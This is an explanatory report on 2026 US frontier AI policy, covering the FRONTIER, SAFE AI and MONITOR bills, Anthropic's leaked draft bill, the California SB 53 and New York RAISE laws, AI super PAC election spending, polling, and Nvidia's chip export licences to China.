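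*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that the federal draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The state laws apply some duties to frontier developers of any size. Under the draft, a start-up with less revenue than that could have raised billions of dollars and trained a dangerous model without being covered.

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its basic duties would apply to anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, regardless of revenue. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and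 $10 billion in AI spending would also need an assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

These evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A very useful model could therefore pass even if it carried a lot of risk. An evaluator that did careless work could lose its licence, but victims of a disaster could sue it only for wilful misconduct.

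The evaluators could not block anything themselves. If one of them found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's training, its use inside the company or its release. "Catastrophic" here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The procedure would run like this:

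1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order lasting 90 days. To renew the final order, the Secretary must show that the danger still exists.
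4. The company can challenge the final order in court. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

The Secretary could halt a model for up to 135 days before having to justify the order again. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

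The same part of the bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from a president who invoked safety to punish them, but it would leave the country dependent on one cabinet member's judgement. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better algorithms may eventually allow a company to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

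### One national standard or many

The bill included the override of state laws in exchange for its federal powers. Under the bill, states could no longer impose new obligations on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. They could still protect children, regulate users of AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws.

Supporters argue that a developer shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasted the bill's "clear, uniform" standards with a patchwork of state laws in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. There are good reasons to regulate frontier AI nationally. A company sells the same model in every state, so one large state's legislature can end up setting the rules for people who never elected it. Judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon may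 also require classified knowledge that no state has.

The industry's estimate of the benefits is less convincing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws barely slow adoption, more than nine-tenths of the projected savings would disappear.

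CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131. Few of those laws deal with training frontier models. Trahan's office named frontier safety laws in only three states, and FPF found just a few notable differences between the June draft and the state laws it examined. A frontier developer therefore has only a handful of similar laws to follow. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for an ordinary business that uses AI to screen job applicants across the country, but the FRONTIER Act would do little for that business because it leaves states free to regulate users of AI.

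Defenders of state laws reply that the federal government wants to remove working rules before it has any of its own. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the June override a "generational mistake". He argued that states had acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

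The July bill did not satisfy the critics. ARI objected that its override would start immediately, while the market for private evaluators would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support part of this complaint, because developers would have a year to publish their first safety frameworks. The override covered fewer subjects than in June, but it no longer had a three-year limit. ARI added that the bill let developers decide whether to release seriously dangerous models. This is true unless the danger is imminent, in which case the Secretary could intervene.

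The states' strongest argument is Congress's record. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) was published on September 17. Two of the more modest bills would restore some of the government's knowledge without giving it the power to stop anything. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. The other, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the testing center track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

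### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Its thresholds for harm were similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but its procedure for stopping a model was very different. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there, and no other agency or official could do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

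Which side has to go to court first matters because it affects whether a disputed model is available during the case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stays off the market, while under Anthropic's draft it would stay on the market until a judge ruled against it. The draft would also require the judge to decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

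The draft was weaker on evaluators too. They would register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. States could do little, because the draft overrode the same kinds of state law as the FRONTIER Act did and also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

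There is a reasonable case for making officials go to court first. An official who can halt a company's main product overnight can use that threat to demand unrelated concessions, and Anthropic had recently been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Hashim himself describes the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch". He also praises the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape their developer's control and automated AI research. But the risk of abuse does not justify letting evaluators certify themselves or denying the department any power to set a standard.

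Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The episode is good evidence of what a leading developer wanted, but not of what it could get. It looks like an attempt at corrosive capture, in which a company accepts a law but tries to keep it weak. Stigler's theory that industries seek licences to keep out newcomers doesn't fit, since the draft had no licences.

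### Three proposals in December 2026

By then, the politics had shifted toward preserving stronger state laws. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption", under which federal rules would set a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three released a discussion draft in early December, and California Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act.

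*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what a company must do before it can release a model.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | Effect on state laws |
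|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | Overrides them in three areas |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides them in similar areas, and stops states from suspending models |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The federal government, but without binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws survive |
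| MONITOR Act | The federal government, by refusing the approval that every advanced model would need before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |

The MONITOR Act would reverse the present default by requiring developers to wait for permission before releasing a model. Private organisations would carry out the evaluations, as under the FRONTIER Act.

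Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models harmed third parties by doing things nobody intended. The testing center could also make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues conclude would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The Act is the only one of the three that would give the government a say in how fast companies develop AI.

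Its main weakness is the timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, by which time companies would probably have replaced their current models several times.

Under a federal floor, companies would still have to follow any stricter state law, which is a drawback for those who wanted uniform rules. Somebody would also have to decide which laws are stricter, which can be unclear if, for example, one state requires more frequent audits and another requires faster incident reports. CCIA had not said by late November whether it would accept a floor, and Broadband Breakfast asked whether one would leave the industry with the patchwork it already has.

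None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control the House, which should help, but in December only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. Obernolte was still in talks with Trahan and had not signed on to her revised bill. Republican interest extends to the Senate, where Josh Hawley of Missouri joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in September to press for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

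Trump could veto whatever passes, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. His position may be less fixed than that suggests, since Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect write into law what his administration was already doing by December under a voluntary agreement with the companies.

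## State AI laws, industry election spending and what voters want

The state laws that the White House wanted to override were already much weaker than their sponsors had intended. The California and New York legislatures had each passed a bill banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models. California's governor vetoed one bill, New York's governor negotiated a rewrite of the other, and neither ban survived. AI investors, executives and companies then spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, but they gained much less from that spending than from the weakening of the state bills.

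### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released or used a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

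Companies had already won changes to the bill by then. Anthropic asked its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to stop the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener dropped the agency and mostly limited lawsuits to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic then gave the bill tentative support, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, because he thought it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

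Newsom also objected that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) treats SB 1047 as an earlier version of this law. SB 53 has the same 10²⁶ threshold but no release ban, compulsory audit or shutdown requirement, so the duties in SB 1047 had probably bothered Newsom most.

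Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it signed an agreement with the federal testing center or joined the EU's code of practice. The law is much narrower than that request, letting the state accept equivalent federal rules only for incident reporting.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and both chambers had passed it by June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have made large developers put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deploying a model, and barred them from deploying one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a state court to enforce the ban by blocking a release.

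Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in their next session, and Hochul negotiated such a deal. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law, but New York kept several important provisions, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes.

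| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security, safety protocol and a way to shut the model down | None | None | None |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and implement | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
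| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Some of the most important cuts are in the definitions. The act as passed defined deploying a model to include using it, so the ban could have applied to some uses inside the company. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines deploying as making the model available to outsiders.

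The original act also required a developer to report the theft of model weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended act requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, the developer would therefore not have to tell New York until someone had been hurt or killed, when the warning would be of little use.

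The amendment strengthened the law in a few places. A catastrophe now means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100, and includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must also report to the state on the risks of using models internally. The new text no longer requires a harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

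It is harder to say who was responsible for each cut. Technology companies had lobbied Hochul to weaken the bill. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had complained in June 2025 that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The maximum fine for a first violation then fell by 90%. But Hochul also had a legitimate reason to copy California, because two large states with nearly the same law are easier for companies to deal with and harder for the White House to portray as a patchwork. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that industry pressure plausibly caused the change, and here the other reasons favored the same changes as the pressure did.

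### What the surviving laws require

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), while California's has applied since the start of 2026. Companies that only build products on somebody else's model are exempt from New York's act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The main duties in both states fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such a company must:

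1. Publish a framework that says how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it decides whether to release a model. It must follow this framework and review it every year.
2. Publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments and saying how far outside evaluators were involved.
3. Send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
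4. Report critical safety incidents to the state, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody could be about to die.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish a simpler report with each model. No frontier developer may make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

These laws make some voluntary commitments enforceable, since a company can be fined for ignoring its published safety framework. But the company sets its own risk thresholds and can loosen them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so it has some reason to promise little. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's new cap as $1 million per violation, though Hochul's announcement of the deal listed fines of up to $3 million for repeat offences. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue,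 and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

New York's legislators acknowledged in the amended act that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The laws mostly require other developers to do the same and prevent the major ones from dropping or weakening their commitments. That is a useful result, so even if the industry did cause the cuts, this would only be weak capture. Neither state can order a company to delay a release because its model is too dangerous.

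### Who paid for the AI super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not donate to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). This figure is separate from counts of spending on AI-generated ads, which cover ads that campaigns made with AI tools, whatever their subject.

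Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future started in August 2025 to back candidates friendly to the industry and oppose those it thought would hold AI back (Fortune, 2025). It wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Public First began a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

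| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known sources of money | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | A nonprofit that Anthropic helps fund, and Anthropic staff |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

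The spending figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which compile federal election filings. Totals differ slightly between trackers because they stop at different dates and include different groups.

Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future's main committee had raised by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations were not OpenAI's money, though other politicians may not care much about the difference.

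The Leading the Future network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, but that total included nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that filings for the network's super PACs showed only $50.8 million. The filings are the better guide to what the network could spend on candidates, because a group that wants to frighten them benefits from announcing a large total.

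Anthropic's role is harder to trace. In February 2026, it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation (WYSU, 2026). Transformer lists two corporate gifts totalling $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections. This restriction has limited effect, because money for other work can free up the rest of the nonprofit's budget for elections. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million in all (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), and it does not have to name the other donors.

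Six members of Anthropic's staff openly gave about $3.15 million to the Public First super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks' largest fight was over Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

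In December 2025, Leading the Future began running ads that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration agency ICE. One said that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building technology for deportations. City & State (2026) reported that his campaign called this "false and defamatory" and demanded that the ads stop. AI super PACs used the same approach elsewhere, running ads in Texas that did not mention AI at all, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The industry would presumably have talked more about AI regulation if it had been confident that voters shared its view.

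By February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In early June, Transformer counted $4.17 million spent against Bores and $5.50 million spent for him, including $3.01 million from the Public First network. The network ultimately spent about $13.2 million on Bores, more than three-quarters of it in roughly the last three weeks.

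Published spending totals for the race differ. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on it, or 42% of their spending on primaries. Rogelberg gives a total of $27 million ($19 million for Bores and $8 million against) because it includes other groups that favoured AI safety rules. Sataua puts all outside spending at more than $40 million, the most for any House primary that year.

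Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, who won with 39% of the vote. The result does not clearly show that Leading the Future's spending worked. Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, and Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher also supports much the same AI rules as Bores, and on election night he told both camps that he would not take his cues from either of them.

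The campaign may have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future was warning legislators not to regulate AI without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to defend those who did. Bores likewise argued in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026) that the result would show other politicians whether anyone could rein in AI.

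It would be hard to tell if the warning had scared legislators out of writing bills, because there is no record of unwritten bills. But members of Congress proposed stronger frontier AI bills after the primary than before it, so the warning can't have worked very well.

### What the money bought in November

After New York, the networks grew cautious. The AI super PACs put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, according to an analysis Sledge published five days before the vote. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

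Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. Leading the Future copied the model of Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half its money had gone to losers. Spending on a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, though it may still buy a meeting later.

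The competitive races are therefore more informative. The table uses figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and includes some primary spending.

| Race | AI money | Did that side win? |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | No |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | No |
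| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | No |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Yes |
| Florida 25th District | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | No |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | No |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Yes |
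| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Yes |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | No |

Party predicts the result in every row except Nebraska, where Ricketts's opponent was an independent, while the candidates' views on AI predict very little. In Florida's 25th District, the network that wants light regulation backed the Democrat, who won, and the network that wants strong safeguards backed the Republican, who lost. Leading the Future put half its money behind Republicans in a very bad year for the party, so it would probably have had a poor record whatever voters thought of AI.

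South Carolina offers the strongest evidence of a backlash against AI groups' election spending. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 4.4 points in a state that usually elects Republicans. The spending may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews something to campaign on. On the same day, according to Stan, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which suggests that the nickname was an effective criticism. But nobody can know how Graham would have done without the ads, and Democrats also won Senate seats in states where AI groups had spent little or nothing.

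Other wealthy donors also did badly. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, and Brown won. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Elon Musk's choice lost in Texas. The billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. The election shows that money couldn't save candidates from a strong national swing, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of money on a close race in an ordinary year, or on lobbying.

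The contrast with New York's law fits Culpepper's theory that business does better when the public isn't paying attention. The RAISE Act lost its release ban in negotiations that few voters followed. The campaign against its sponsor cost more than $8 million, attracted national attention and helped elect somebody with the same policy. Stan reports that in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

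### What voters say they want

Polls in 2026 found majorities for rules much stricter than those in force. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% wanted a pause. The poll was taken no later than October 12, when the article was published, but the article doesn't give its sample or full wording.

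The second result depends heavily on the wording. As Austin describes it, the pause would cover both AI development and data centre construction, to put safeguards in place. Somebody worried about electricity bills could say yes without having any opinion on frontier models. The stated purpose also makes a pause sound sensible and temporary. Support might well fall if respondents were told how long the pause would last, or that China might not join in. More people supported a pause than regulation, which is odd because a pause would be a very strict form of regulation. Perhaps "immediate" put some people off, or perhaps many respondents were expressing general unease rather than choosing between policies.

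Austin also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That question at least mentions a drawback, but people who already think AI is moving too fast would see slower development as a benefit. Their answers therefore don't show whether they would give up something they value, such as cheaper services or higher pay.

| Poll | Finding | Main weakness |
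|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March 2026 | 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits | Measures an attitude and names no policy |
| Blue Rose Research, reported June 2026 | AI ranked 29th of 39 issues among more than 6,000 respondents | Predates the autumn campaign |
| Wall Street Journal, reported October 2026 | 57% for immediate federal regulation, 63% for a pause | Combines AI development with data centres |
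| Quinnipiac, reported October 2026 | 86% for independent safety standards | Mentions only a cost that many would welcome |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | More than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice | Combines the same two subjects |

Voters can prefer a policy without caring much about it, and a politician can safely ignore a large majority if nobody in it will change their vote over the issue. The Blue Rose result, which Rogelberg reported, suggested that AI was such an issue in June, although its importance to voters had risen more than that of any other issue. The NBC exit poll suggests the opposite. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI.

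Both results could be right, because opinion may have changed between June and November. The method also matters, because respondents who rank 39 issues must weigh AI against prices, health care and crime, while those asked only about AI can call it important without comparing it with anything else. Lau and colleagues' account of the exit poll does not show how many voters would have chosen another candidate if AI had not been an issue, or whether those who cared about AI wanted model testing, lower power bills or job protection.

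These weaknesses reduce the evidence of public support for any particular policy more than the evidence of support for regulation in general. None of the polls found a majority wanting fewer rules, and the questions differed enough that one badly worded question can't explain all the results. Most Americans probably want more regulation of AI, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that 63% want Congress to stop the next training run.

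### A change in political will

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and took the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Voters had many reasons besides AI to vote for Democrats, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

By early December, the winners had mostly made promises. Incoming committee chairs planned investigations of AI companies, chip sales and data centres. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had declined to rule out a select committee on AI, but some of the incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader and passed over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats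 will need at least four Republican votes, and the president could still veto any bill that passes.

Celeste Maloy of Utah is one Republican who has changed position. She co-sponsored the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the December proposals, after Public First had spent $998,700 supporting her. The spending does not establish that Public First bought her support, because super PACs choose politicians who already agree with them. Anthropic's money, through Public First, may have helped keep Maloy in Congress, but the act goes beyond what Anthropic had asked for, giving the government far more power over developers than the bill the company was circulating in October.

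The states may act sooner. Lau and colleagues note that many winning candidates promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance. Democrats also gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Data centre rules would affect how fast companies can add compute, but they would not give a state any say over what a company trains or releases. A legislature that wanted that power would have to revive something like the release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and the governor would have to sign the bill.

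## Nvidia's chip sales to China

The federal government needs no new law to influence who trains frontier models, because it already controls exports of advanced chips. Nvidia needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell them to China. Since 2025, the Trump administration has restricted one Nvidia chip and then allowed it, approved a much faster one, and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries.

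### How an export licence works

US export rules apply to Nvidia's chips even though factories in Taiwan make them, because the chips depend on American technology. A sale to China goes through four steps:

1. Nvidia checks whether the chip needs a licence. The answer depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who is buying it and what they will use it for.
2. If it does, Nvidia applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The application gives the quantity, the buyer and the intended use.
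3. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal through a series of committees and finally to the president.
4. BIS refuses the licence or grants it, often with conditions about who may use the chips and what the seller must check.

Congress has no vote on individual licences, and the applications are normally confidential. A president can therefore loosen or tighten export controls by telling officials to change how they judge applications, and the public may not learn who bought the chips.

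Chips are easier to control than anything else a developer needs. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in minutes, and researchers can move abroad, but a large training run needs thousands of physical chips that only a few companies can supply. In written testimony to Congress, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called China's lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" in its effort to overtake the United States (Pottinger, 2026). Pottinger firmly opposes chip sales, but Chinese demand for millions of Nvidia's and AMD's chips supports his point.

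An export licence controls where a chip goes, but it gives officials little control over what the buyer trains with it in the years afterwards, and none over what OpenAI or Google trains in the United States. Export controls therefore affect which countries and companies can compete at the frontier much more than they affect how carefully any of them develops AI.

### The H20 and the 15% that Nvidia never paid

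The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips for China in 2022. Officials expected the controls to hurt Nvidia's sales but believed America's lead in AI was at stake, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. By early 2025, the best of these was the H20.

The chip industry expected Trump to restrict the H20 too. In April 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) reported that the White House then dropped the planned restriction. Whether or not the dinner caused the change, the Commerce Department restricted the chip later that month.

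The department reversed itself again in July. Nvidia announced that the government had "assured" it of licences, according to S&P Global. In August, Trump said that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China.

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees on December 2, 2026 that the company had refused to pay the government without a legal requirement and had paid nothing on the few H20s it shipped (Evans, 2026, *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*). Nvidia's legal position was strong because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law bars the government from charging fees for licence applications.

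### The decision to allow the H200

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 but less powerful than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still cannot sell to China. According to Evans, Teter testified that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licences for the H200. Huang met Trump at the White House on December 3, and five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China.

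Trump also wanted 25% of the proceeds. MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* calls this a share of profits, while Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) calls it a share of sales, which would be larger. Evans notes that Trump then put a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and some other advanced chips in January. The government could collect the tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, so it did not have to tax an export or rely on Nvidia's goodwill.

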